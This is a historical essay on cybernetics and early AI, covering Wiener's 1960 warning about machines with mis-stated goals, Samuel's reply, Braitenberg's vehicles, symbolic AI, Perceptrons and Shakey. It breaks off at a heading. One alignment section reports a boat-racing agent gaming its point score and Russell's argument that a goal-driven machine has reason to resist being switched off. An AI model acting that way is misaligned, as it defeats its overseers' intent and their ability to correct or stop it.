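Wiener's 1960 paper grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. He wanted to refute the popular belief that machines cannot be original because nothing comes out of them that people have not put in. He thought people who believed this also assumed that they could step in and change what a machine was doing at any time. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which can make them both effective and dangerous.

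Wiener's evidence came from games. A simple game-playing machine uses fixed weights, so an opponent can reuse any trick that beats it. A learning machine stops periodically to review its past games and look for the weights that best separate wins from losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours such machines were markedly better at checkers than their programmers, though still clumsy in the endgame. Samuel himself gave a shorter time, 8 or 10 hours.

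Wiener was wrong about chess when he wrote that the learning machines of the day "play a fair amateur game", which he later in the paper called respectable. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner who had just learned the rules, on a six-by-six board with no bishops. Alex Bernstein's program at IBM, finished about two years later, played the full game and took around eight minutes a move, but a competent player could beat it easily. Neither program learned from its games. Wiener seems to have assumed, from what he knew about checkers programs, that chess programs were only a little behind.

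The mistake does little harm to his thesis, since one game is enough to support it. He also passed on a forecast from friends that machines would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. The forecast was right, since the program Belle earned the title of master in the United States in 1983. But Belle relied on very fast search on special hardware and did not learn.

Wiener conceded in the paper that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that machines might work too fast for that understanding to come in time. If a machine finishes its task before anyone has understood what it was doing, criticism comes too late to help, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may already have hit the wall.

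He put this in terms of feedback. A patient with good muscles may still be unable to stand if he cannot sense where his limbs are. Similarly, a machine's operator may have a working switch and not know when to use it. The most original part of the paper is this treatment of the person supervising a machine as part of a control loop, which fails if its information is missing or late.

Wiener then turned to machines that pursue the goal they have, when it is not quite the goal their owners meant:

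- A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, unsalable bottles have bankrupted him.
- A learning machine controls the button in a nuclear war. Nobody can train it on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so it trains on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and lose the country.
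- In the old story, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and does not know the spell to stop it. His master comes back just before he drowns.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they should check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

The examples do not all support the same point. The broom does not learn, and the bottle factory does not need to. The factory is not very fast either, since its owner had six months to look inside his warehouse. Both show that a badly stated goal can do harm even when the machine is stupid and slow. Only the war machine combines all of Wiener's worries, because it learns, acts too fast for anyone to stop it, and has a score in place of a purpose. Wiener gave no real case of a learning machine going wrong in this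 way.

Wiener thought that for a long time the brain would be better than machines at some level of reasoning, though that level might keep rising. But he also wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," and compared the owner of an intelligent machine to a Roman with a clever Greek slave, who must often have dominated his master.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of his answer. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will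 is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

This is a strange claim from Samuel, who had shown a year earlier that a program could learn to beat its author. Whether he contradicted himself depends on what "put in" means. He is right if it covers everything that follows from the program and its inputs, though that includes a great deal that the programmer does not know and could not work out in a lifetime. If it covers only what the programmer knew or chose, his own program is a counterexample, because he did not choose its final weights and, by his own description, did not even know which of them should be positive.

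Wiener's argument depends only on the second meaning. He had already granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but he denied that they would understand it in time. He had not claimed that machines have wills. In a paper from the early 1950s, he had written that the danger of machines lay in our own stupidities and shortcomings in material form, not in "an independent will".

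Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions even helps to explain how the bottle factory bankrupts its owner, even though people supplied all of the machine's instructions. The owner specifies maximum production, and the machine follows its rules to derive the next shift's output from that goal.

The choice that Samuel offered at the end would not have troubled most cyberneticians. McCulloch and Ashby were ready to believe that people are mechanical, and said so in their professional work. To trouble them, Samuel would have needed to argue that the human will is more than a mechanism, but he only assumes this in the quoted passage.

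The part of his reply that survives is that people who write and run a program are responsible for the harm it causes, and cannot excuse themselves by saying the machine had ideas of its own. Samuel (1981) returned to this when he reviewed the earlier Wiener paper. He complained that people who shared Wiener's later view were "flaying the computer for man's failings", and called that view an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He also admitted that computers had gone far beyond what Wiener had thought possible in handling information. He still agreed with Wiener's earlier remark about our own stupidities, but apparently did not notice that it describes the man with the bottles well.

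### The 1960 paper and AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, now treat Wiener's paper as an early statement of their problem. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the sentence about the purpose put into the machine and compares the problem to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In 2016 Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues opened a technical paper with the same sentence. They proposed a machine that starts out uncertain about what a person wants and has to learn it from what the person does, instead of being given a fixed purpose.

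They also have the kind of example Wiener lacked. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but its average score was about 20 per cent higher than that of human players. This is almost exactly the victory on points that Wiener described, though only a game was at stake.

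Wiener's famous sentence applies only to machines with which "we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started" them. The boat was not such a machine, because anyone could have switched it off. Wiener thought interference would fail because people would find out too late. Russell adds that the machine may have a reason to prevent it. A machine that has been switched off cannot fetch the coffee, so a sufficiently capable machine with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stay on. Wiener does not make this argument in his paper, though the passage about the slave comes close. The argument does not require a will of the kind Samuel denied, because staying switched on would be a subsidiary intention in his sense.

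## Braitenberg's vehicles: easy to build, hard to explain from outside

Samuel's program and the perceptron ended up with settings that their makers had not chosen. In 1984 the Italian brain anatomist Valentino Braitenberg published *Vehicles*, a short book about the opposite case, machines whose every wire the reader knows. He was interested in what someone who had not seen the wires would think was inside. The book consists of thought experiments about 14 kinds of imaginary vehicle, most of them more complicated than the one before, and Braitenberg describes their behaviour in the language of psychology.

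By then he had spent three decades trying to work out what brains do from how they are wired. He counted nerve cells and catalogued the ways in which bundles of fibres join, split and cross, adding some patterns that do not occur in nature (Negrello 2013, *Valentino Braitenberg*). In 1965 he speculated that so many nerve fibres in vertebrates cross from one side to the other because a distant ancestor steered by smell. His early vehicles also rely mainly on crossed wires. Shalizi points out in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy* that people had built some very similar machines in the 1940s and 1950s; the tortoises are the obvious example.

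### Two sensors and two wheels

Vehicle 1 has one sensor and one motor. Suppose it swims in a pond and its motor runs faster in warmer water. It cannot steer, though friction knocks it off course. If it goes twice as fast in the warm half of the pond as in the cold half, each trip through the cold half takes twice as long, so it spends two-thirds of its time there. Someone watching would probably say it likes the cold.

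Vehicles 2 and 3 have two sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each wheel with its own motor. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on either the same side or the opposite side. The wire can be excitatory, so that more light makes the wheel turn faster, or inhibitory, so that more light slows the wheel down.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right sensor 0.5. Each wheel's speed equals the reading it receives if the wires are excitatory, or one minus that reading if they are inhibitory. The vehicle turns towards its slower wheel.

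| Vehicle | Wires | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turn | Braitenberg's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | straight, excitatory | 0.8 | 0.5 | right, away from the lamp | fear |
| 2b | crossed, excitatory | 0.5 | 0.8 | left, towards the lamp | aggression |
| 3a | straight, inhibitory | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | left, towards the lamp | love |
| 3b | crossed, inhibitory | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | right, away from the lamp | exploring |

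Vehicles 2b and 3a both turn towards the lamp at the same rate, so their different names come from their speeds. If both sensors read 0.95 just in front of the lamp, 2b is going at 0.95 and hits it, while 3a has slowed to 0.05 and is about to stop. Braitenberg wrote that 2b acts "as if it wanted to destroy" its target and that 3a stays close by "in quiet admiration". The coward, 2a, turns away and slows down once it reaches the dark. The explorer, 3b, is slow near the lamp and speeds up as it leaves, as if to look for a better one.

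Accounts of 3b differ a little. In teaching notes from the University of Sussex, it comes to rest facing away from the lamp, while in Shaikh and Rañó's *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience* (2020), it accelerates into the distance. Both can happen, because with the speeds used here it rests only where both sensors read 1, and a nudge into dimmer light starts it moving again.

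Whether the names fit also depends on where the lamp is. If it is directly ahead, both sensors give the same reading and the coward, 2a, drives straight into it. But the slightest difference between the readings turns 2a further away from the lamp and 2b back towards it. Swapping the wires changes positive feedback into negative feedback, just as reversing a connection turned Wiener's Bedbug into the Moth.

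With two equal lamps, the loving vehicle 3a seems to choose one. Schöner, Faubel and colleagues show in *Embodied Neural Dynamics* that heading for either lamp is stable, because small errors correct themselves, while heading between them is unstable. The vehicle therefore goes to whichever lamp it was facing more directly at the start. By the same reasoning, Walter was only partly right that a machine with two photocells would drive between two lights and miss both. That would happen only while the lights were so distant or so close together that they blended into one bright patch. Schöner and colleagues add that Braitenberg did not recognise how much of his vehicles' behaviour depends on stability.

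### From thresholds to optimism

Vehicle 3c has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, and each pair can have its own wiring. It might turn away from heat and charge at light bulbs. Braitenberg wrote that we "cannot help admitting" that the vehicle has values, and even knowledge.

The wires in Vehicle 4 respond less simply. In one version, more light speeds a wheel up only to a certain point, then slows it down. Such a vehicle may approach a lamp, turn away when the light gets too strong and circle back, much as Walter said his tortoises did. In another version, the wheels stay still until the sensor reading reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the vehicle does nothing as the light slowly brightens from 0.3 to 0.59, then suddenly sets off at 0.6. It looks as if it had been thinking it over, and a summary from Sarah Lawrence College suggests that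 an observer might be tempted to credit it with free will.

In Vehicle 5, threshold devices send signals to each other, like the all-or-nothing nerve cells of McCulloch and Pitts. A device with two inputs and a threshold of two responds only when both inputs are on, while one with a threshold of one responds when either is on. Shalizi notes that these vehicles can also make marks outside themselves and use them to guide their logic.

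A hobbyist could build every vehicle up to this point from Braitenberg's description, and Sarah Lawrence College's summary describes Vehicles 1 to 5 as easy to make as mobile robots. The descriptions of the later vehicles are different in kind.

Builders make Vehicle 6 by picking up vehicles that are running about and copying them carelessly. Vehicles that wreck themselves or leave the laboratory are not copied, so a copying mistake that helps a vehicle survive will spread. Anyone could set this up, but Braitenberg could not say what it would produce, and the builders would not necessarily understand the successful wirings.

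Vehicle 7 learns by association. Braitenberg invented a wire for it called Mnemotrix, which conducts better the more often the parts at its two ends are active together. If bright things in the vehicle's world are usually hot, light alone will come to have some of the effects of heat. Walter's CORA could acquire only one such link, while Mnemotrix connects every pair of parts, and 100 parts form 4,950 pairs.

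Later vehicles have built-in ways of representing space and time. For example, they can detect motion by delaying a signal. If two sensors are 1 cm apart and the vehicle delays the first one's signal by a tenth of a second, the two signals arrive together only when something moves from the first sensor to the second at 10 cm a second.

A second invented wire, Ergotrix, conducts in only one direction and gets stronger when one part becomes active shortly after another. Mnemotrix can link smoke with fire, while Ergotrix can link lightning to the thunder that follows. Shalizi could not think of a material that behaves like this but thought a few circuit elements could imitate it.

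With so many links, activity could spread until every part was on at once. Braitenberg prevents this with negative feedback. When total activity rises, all the thresholds rise too, so only the most strongly excited parts stay active. These excite other parts, and the activity moves from group to group like a train of thought.

A later vehicle uses what it has learned about sequences to predict what will happen next, though strong rules that evolved for survival can overrule the prediction. The last vehicle favours the more agreeable of the futures it predicts. Braitenberg likened this to optimism and argued that it is useful, because acting on a hopeful prediction helps make it come true.

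For the later vehicles, Braitenberg says what a part does without giving a circuit that does it. Shalizi thinks that all the vehicles could be built, and a programmer today could simulate Mnemotrix and attach a trained network to make the predictions. But the programmer would have to make most of the important decisions. Braitenberg planned to add small, understandable parts until readers couldn't resist describing the vehicles as having minds, but the parts of the later vehicles are neither small nor fully specified.

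### The mathematics of simple vehicles

Even the two-sensor vehicles are hard to predict. Braitenberg gave no equations for them. Rañó, who produced the first joint mathematical analysis of Vehicles 2 and 3, complained that roboticists used them only for teaching because there was no theory.

Braitenberg wrote that the loving vehicle, 3a, would stay near its lamp "to all future time", but it may never reach the lamp. Suppose that its wheels are 10 cm apart and turning at 0.2 and 0.5, as in the table. It then follows a circle with a radius of

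10/2 × (0.5 + 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) ≈ 11.7 cm.

If the lamp happens to be at the centre of this circle, the readings stay constant, so the wheel speeds do too, and the vehicle circles the lamp without getting any closer. Finding out whether a slight push would break the pattern takes more mathematics. *Results on the Convergence of Braitenberg Vehicle 3a* shows that repeating paths exist around sources of one simple shape, that the vehicle can oscillate, and that it settles only under certain conditions. These conditions involve the vehicle's dimensions as well as its wiring, so two vehicles with identical wiring might differ in whether they "love" the lamp.

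The aggressive vehicle is no easier to explain. In *A systematic analysis of the Braitenberg vehicle 2b for point-like stimulus sources*, Rañó found that it can follow complex and unexpected paths around very simple sources.

Vehicle 3a can be improved by making its wheels respond to how fast the light is changing as well as to how bright it is, as in *Temporal changes in stimulus perception improve bio-inspired source seeking* (2019). The equations then become circular, because the wheel speeds and the change in the light depend on each other. Cockroaches have smell cells that respond to changes of this sort, and Shaikh and Rañó report that a similar addition reduced the swings in the path of a vehicle modelled on a cockroach.

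Hotton and Yoshimi's *The Open Dynamics of Braitenberg Vehicles* (2024) takes about 250 pages to analyse what happens when two vehicles respond to each other. The vehicles can meander, wind around or follow each other. Part of the analysis covers relative equilibria, in which the vehicles keep the same position relative to each other while the pair moves, for instance by revolving. In UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024), Yoshimi said that the book, which took ten years, "confirmed and expanded" Braitenberg's ideas. It confirms that very simple vehicles can follow a great variety of paths, but this is not evidence that animals produce their paths in the same way.

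*Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior* (2026) describes a simulated vehicle whose excitatory wires are only partly crossed. If the sensors again read 0.8 and 0.5 and a quarter of each signal is crossed, the left wheel gets 0.725 and the right gets 0.575, so the vehicle turns away from the lamp. If half is crossed, both wheels get 0.65 and it goes straight. If three-quarters is crossed, it turns towards the lamp.

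The simulation picked a new wiring at random every time the vehicle touched a wall, more than 200,000 times. The vehicle spent 46.3 per cent of its time with the wiring that trapped it, almost exactly the predicted 46.4 per cent. It took longer to get back to a wall with this wiring, which an observer might have mistaken for a preference. The prediction relied on separate runs that measured how long the vehicle kept going with each wiring, so somebody still had to run the vehicle to find out what the wirings did.

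### Real vehicles

Building the early vehicles is as easy as Braitenberg suggested. *Braitenberg Creatures* (Hogg, Martin and Resnick, 1991) describes 12 machines made of LEGO bricks with simple circuits inside. In *Braitenberg Vehicles explore Reality*, Roth, Heinzle and colleagues describe giving each group of three pupils in Zurich, aged 12 to 16, a vehicle and a torch. After a ten-minute introduction, the pupils tried out different wirings themselves, and several groups presented the behaviours they had found.

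In *From Bricks To Brains*, Dawson (2010) describes his LEGO version of Vehicle 2. It contains a small computer, but the program only sets each motor's speed to the percentage of light at one sensor. As Braitenberg had predicted, the robot avoided a single lamp when its wires were straight and approached it when they were crossed.

Other results were less expected. When the sensors were angled so that their fields of view overlapped, a robot with crossed wires avoided distant lamps and attacked nearby ones. In a dark room, the robots crept along and stopped under a hanging lamp, which is odd for machines that go faster in brighter light. Perhaps their sensors faced forwards and no longer caught the lamp's light. Dawson also points out that real motors and sensors are never perfectly matched, a flaw that computer simulations usually leave out. If the right motor is slightly weaker than the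 left, the robot will veer to the right even when both sensors read the same.

It is apparently much easier to build a robot that does something interesting than one that does what you want. A former student of Dawson's wanted one robot to follow another, so she mounted a lamp on the leader's back. The second robot did not follow, even after she built stronger lamps with their own battery packs. Other people who watched the robots noticed that they were responding to the lamps in complicated ways, which she had missed because she was looking for a convoy. Elsewhere in the book, Dawson says that Vehicle 2 can follow a machine with a light on it, but he does not explain why it worked in that case.

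### Testing the law

Braitenberg concluded that it is easier to invent a mechanism that produces some behaviour than to work out the mechanism by watching the behaviour. He called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". He also wrote that "when we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity", a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

The first claim holds up fairly well, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Someone who saw only which way 2b and 3a turned could not tell them apart. The student's convoy shows that invention is easy only if the inventor is not too particular about the result. The mathematics also shows that a machine's behaviour can be hard to predict even when you know its wiring completely.

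One of Dawson's robots, which trailed a pen and drew a tangled line, is a good illustration of the second claim. Somebody who tried to reproduce the line with a program of moves and turns would need a long program, and might conclude that the robot contained something equally long. The robot had two sensors and two motors and was following a lamp. The complexity of the line came from the lamp's movements, which is a reason not to look for all the complexity inside the machine.

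Observers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a mechanism is simpler than it is. *Order-Based Representation in Random Networks of Cortical Neurons* includes a video of a LEGO vehicle that three researchers at the Technion in Israel connected to a large network of living brain cells. Every five seconds, readings from the vehicle's left and right ultrasonic sensors were converted into stimulation at two different places in the network, and the order in which the cells fired showed which side the nearer object was on. An observer who had learned from Braitenberg to expect simple mechanisms would have guessed that the vehicle contained only a couple of wires.

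The law also doesn't show that real minds are simple. Shalizi concludes only that nature's way of doing things may not be "insuperably complicated". That is fair, because the vehicles show that behaviour can look complicated even when the mechanism behind it is simple. But Braitenberg chose examples in which a few wires were enough, and his own counts of cells and fibres are much better evidence about what is in a brain.

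In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij compare the study of the mind with Europe's long attempt to copy Chinese porcelain. Florentine potters produced an imitation in about 1575, and a German alchemist made true porcelain in 1708. In 1794 Josiah Spode made bone china, which is white and translucent like porcelain but contains the ash of cattle bones. Anyone who inferred the Chinese recipe from Spode's success would have wrongly concluded that it included bone ash. Guest and her colleagues think cognitive scientists make a similar mistake when they treat a model's likeness to a brain as a sign that the two work the same way.

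The vehicles are more useful as hypotheses about particular animals. Shaikh and Rañó describe one based on the adult fruit fly, with crossed excitatory wires, which spiralled around a smell much as real flies do. Another was a simulated bat that steered towards whichever side returned the weaker echo. It avoided obstacles without a three-dimensional map of its surroundings, so a real bat could in principle do the same, but testing whether bats do requires experiments on the animals themselves.

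## Minds as programs: why symbolic AI set cybernetics aside

Braitenberg's early vehicles cannot tell anyone what would happen if the lamp were in the next room, and the founders of symbolic AI considered this kind of limitation serious. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he finished in October 1960, Marvin Minsky argued that if a creature can answer a question about an experiment without doing the experiment, something inside it must be acting as a model of the world. A tortoise has no such model. It can find a lamp, but it cannot plan a route, follow an argument or understand an instruction, which were the abilities symbolic researchers thought needed explaining.

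Symbolic AI researchers agreed with the cyberneticians that minds are mechanisms. Minsky rejected Samuel's argument against thinking machines, arguing that a programmer who writes every instruction may still not know what the program will do. The two groups disagreed about what kind of mechanism a mind is.

### Physical symbol systems

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University set out the position most fully in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions. The machine has processes that create, copy, change and destroy these expressions.

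An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if it designates a process that the system can carry out. For example, "parcel 7" designates a parcel if a delivery robot can use the expression to find that parcel, and the robot interprets "fetch parcel 7" by fetching it.

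Designation alone would not exclude the tortoise, because the current from its photocell also makes it behave in ways that depend on the lamp. But Newell and Simon also required expressions to last until something changes them, and the system to be able to create any expression and use a symbol to designate any expression. The photocell's current changes as soon as the lamp goes out, and the tortoise cannot use it to stand for anything else.

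Newell and Simon's hypothesis was that physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", meaning action as broad in scope as a human's. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out to be a symbol system. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and accepted that it could be false.

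They cited twenty years of programs as evidence that symbols are sufficient for intelligence. Chess programs, for instance, had gone from barely playing legally to competing with serious amateurs. They drew on psychology to argue that symbols are also necessary. Experimenters had recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then written programs that worked in a similar way. They also argued that no serious rival theory existed, because behaviourism and Gestalt psychology were too vague.

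The programs showed that symbol systems can do some clever things, but each program handled only one kind of task. The evidence that intelligence requires a symbol system was weaker still, because people can describe how they solve a logic puzzle much better than how they catch a ball. Newell and Simon did not count cybernetics as a rival to their hypothesis, although Ashby had specified the homeostat as exactly as any program.

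### Search and planning

Minsky's main complaint about the cyberneticians' learning machines was that blind search takes too long. He put the number of paths through a game of chess at about 10^120, and he thought Ashby's ultrastability was little more than a machine's tendency "to search until something stops it".

A machine can improve by making small changes and keeping those that help, but only if small changes affect the result. On a combination lock, getting one digit closer to the right number does not open the door any further. Minsky thought really difficult problems were often like this.

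Minsky had learned some of this from SNARC, a network of artificial nerve cells with about 400 vacuum tubes, which he built before his 1954 doctoral thesis. It simulated a rat learning a maze. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky (1996) recalled that it took longer on harder problems, that larger networks sometimes did worse, and that it seemed unable to learn some problems at all. This led him to think about solving problems "from the top down".

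Minsky illustrated the advantage with some arithmetic. If a solution takes 20 steps and there are ten options at each step, a blind search may need 10^20 trials. Four intermediate goals, evenly spaced, divide it into five searches of four steps each:

5 × 10^4 = 50,000 trials.

This is the same saving that Ashby found with his car number plates, and Minsky referred his readers to Ashby. But Ashby wanted the parts of a machine to settle separately and automatically, while Minsky wanted a program to analyse the problem and choose the intermediate goals. The calculation assumes that the program chooses good goals, but even if it first tried a million bad plans of the same length, it would need about two billion times fewer trials than the blind search.

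The General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, chose its goals by comparing its current state with the required one. In an example Minsky gives, it has to turn "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S".

| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Rule the program applies |
|---|---|---|
| S and (not-P implies Q) | S is on the wrong side of "and" | "A and B" equals "B and A" |
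| (not-P implies Q) and S | "implies" in place of "or" | "not-A implies B" equals "A or B" |
| (P or Q) and S | P and Q are the wrong way round | "A or B" equals "B or A" |
| (Q or P) and S | none | none |

The General Problem Solver's method is very close to negative feedback, though a thermostat has only one kind of difference to reduce and one way of reducing it. The program distinguishes several kinds of difference and has a table of methods for reducing each, so how well it works depends on the table. Haigh, in *Conjoined Twins*, a history of early AI, writes that Newell and Simon's techniques worked startlingly well on textbook logic but disappointed when they tried them on other problems.

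### The Dartmouth workshop

The new field got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, a young mathematician there, organised it with Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. Living Internet's *Dartmouth Artificial Intelligence (AI) Conference* quotes their proposal, which started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

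The workshop achieved little. McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and got $7,500. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled that the money arrived in December, when most people already had plans for the summer. Those who came mostly stayed briefly, did no real joint work and continued their existing work. Only two groups had results from working programs: Newell, Simon and Shaw with a program that proved theorems in logic, and Samuel with checkers. McCarthy thought the workshop mattered mainly because it named the subject. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, similarly concludes that it produced no dramatic advances but set AI apart from related fields.

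McCarthy gave more than one reason for the name "artificial intelligence". He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, which they called *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted a modest title. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and for the workshop he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he also chose the name "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him. Mishra (2024), in *What's in a name?*, adds that Wiener was possessive about his ideas and had already clashed with Shannon over who had contributed what to information theory. McCarthy feared that Wiener would dominate a meeting on cybernetics.

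These are recollections from about thirty years later, and McCarthy's 1987 account of the workshop does not mention cybernetics. Kline's *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011) uses unpublished archives to examine what he calls the complex relationships between the fields in the 1950s. The fields overlapped, since Shannon had built a mechanical mouse, Minsky had built SNARC, and the Dartmouth proposal included networks of nerve cells among its topics.

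The more important change was from building machines to writing programs. In his review, McCarthy pointed out that Wiener, Ashby and McCulloch had not thought of programming computers as the key to machine intelligence, though Turing had argued for it in 1950. Programming made new ideas much easier to test. Ashby had to rewire DAMS to try one, while Samuel could change a few instructions and run the same games again.

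### Money and quarrels

The symbolic researchers also received generous funding from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, which began to support computer research in the early 1960s under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. According to McCarthy, Licklider had complained that the military was building large command systems without paying for the basic science behind them, and ARPA offered him an office and a budget to fix this. McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists and biologists to fund it.

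Minsky remembered Licklider as one of the young Harvard professors "on the frontier" of cybernetics. But ARPA's money went largely to a few computer laboratories, which trained the next generation of researchers. By Haigh's count, four of the first eleven Turing Award winners were Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, who between them founded the three leading American centres for AI.

The cyberneticians had no comparable base, and in the early 1950s Wiener broke off contact with McCulloch and Pitts, just as McCulloch was setting up a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Wiener worked. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman blame the break on a false accusation by his wife. In 1947 Wiener had also publicly refused to help with further weapons research, which made him an unlikely leader for a field that would depend on military money.

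### What a single layer cannot compute

The best-known attack on the cybernetic side was mathematical. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert analysed what Rosenblatt's learning networks could and could not compute. The simplest example is exclusive-or, in which the network receives two signals, each 0 or 1, and has to output "yes" if they differ and "no" if they are the same.

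Suppose a single unit has weights *a* and *b* for the two signals and outputs "yes" if the weighted sum is above a threshold *t*.

| Signals | Correct answer | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0 ≤ t |
| 1, 0 | yes | a > t |
| 0, 1 | yes | b > t |
| 1, 1 | no | a + b ≤ t |

The second and third rows together require a + b to be greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b must also be greater than t. The last row requires the opposite. No weights can satisfy all four rows, so no amount of training can find them.

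An extra unit between the signals and the answer solves the problem. This unit gives 1 only when both signals are 1. With a weight of 1 for each signal and −2 for the extra unit, the sums are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them correctly. Rosenblatt's machine had 512 units in between, so it could compute exclusive-or if one of them happened to have suitable wiring.

Minsky and Papert's stronger results concern how much of a picture these intermediate units would have to take in. To determine whether a picture has an odd number of dark points, at least one unit must receive a signal from every point. Papert (1988) adds in *One AI or Many?* that a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can learn whether a figure is all in one piece.

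Papert retold the rivalry in that essay as the story of Snow White. In his version, cybernetics had two daughters, one who built models of the mind from artificial nerve cells and one who built them from programs. When "Lord DARPA" (the agency's later name) arrived with his money, the second grew jealous and sent Minsky and Papert to kill her sister. Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the book, and said that he and Minsky thought work on networks was wasting money and effort on misleading practical applications. But he denied that they had tried to kill the field. He wrote that more than half the book was about surprising things that perceptrons can do. He blamed its reception on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism to explain everything, which made any limit look like a refutation.

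The book probably did less damage than the fairy tale suggests. Haigh reports a citation study in which work on networks was more prominent than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, then fell far behind in the 1970s and 1980s. Symbolic work therefore seems to have caught up several years before the book appeared.

In 1986 a group of psychologists reported that a network with an intermediate layer had learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training cycles, an average of 558 for each of the four cases. Papert thought this was very slow, and he and Minsky suspected that such methods would not work on problems of a realistic size. Minsky had already predicted in his survey that networks with little built-in structure would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed programs. They were wrong, since the most capable AI systems are now very large trained networks. By about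 1990 Minsky had softened his view and, according to *Logical vs. Analogical*, wanted to build systems with both symbolic and network parts.

### Shakey

Symbolic AI had its own robot, Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute in California built and ran from 1966 to 1972. It was a tall wheeled machine with a television camera, a range finder and wire whiskers that detected collisions. A large computer elsewhere did nearly all the processing and communicated with the robot by radio.

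Shakey moved around a few rooms containing large, plain blocks. The computer detected edges in the camera's picture and used them to locate the blocks and walls. It stored the results as statements in logic, such as "the box is in room 2", which made up Shakey's model of the world.

A planning program called STRIPS described each action by the statements that had to be true first and the changes the action would make to the model. In simplified form, three actions might look like this:

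| Action | Must be true first | Removes from the model | Adds to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| go from room 1 to room 2 | robot in room 1 | robot in room 1 | robot in room 2 |
| go to the box | robot and box in the same room | none | robot beside the box |
| push the box into room 1 | robot beside the box, both in room 2 | robot in room 2, box in room 2 | robot in room 1, box in room 1 |

Suppose the robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and somebody wants the box in room 1. Only pushing the box achieves this, and the robot must be beside the box to push it, so it must first go to room 2. The program works backwards from the goal in this way, much like the General Problem Solver, and finds a plan of three actions: go to room 2, go to the box, and push it into room 1. As Shakey carried out a plan, another program checked which statements still held, so that it could repeat a failed step.

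In 1968 the team devised A*, a method for finding routes that is still widely used. It adds the distance a route has covered to the straight-line distance to the destination, and extends the route with the lowest total. If one route has covered 3 metres with 5 to go and another has covered 6 metres with 1 to go, the totals are 8 and 7, so A* extends the second. Because the remaining distance can never be shorter than a straight line, the route it finds is the shortest. Haigh notes that Edsger Dijkstra had earlier devised a closely related method with no connection to AI.

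Unlike the tortoises, Shakey could accept a new goal and work out a series of actions to achieve it. But it was extremely slow, and could stand still for minutes while it analysed a picture or made a plan. It also needed rooms that its builders had arranged to suit its camera, whereas Elsie had steered around Walter's furniture with two vacuum tubes. Brooks later emphasised this weakness.

Other robots besides Shakey had difficulty with vision. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* listed camera-guided robot arms among its immediate goals, alongside understanding language. Minsky recalled that his group's robot, which had a camera and a hand, was never really reliable. A program that looked for an object's edges would miss some because they were hidden or faint, and would mistake decorations for edges.

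### The Lighthill report

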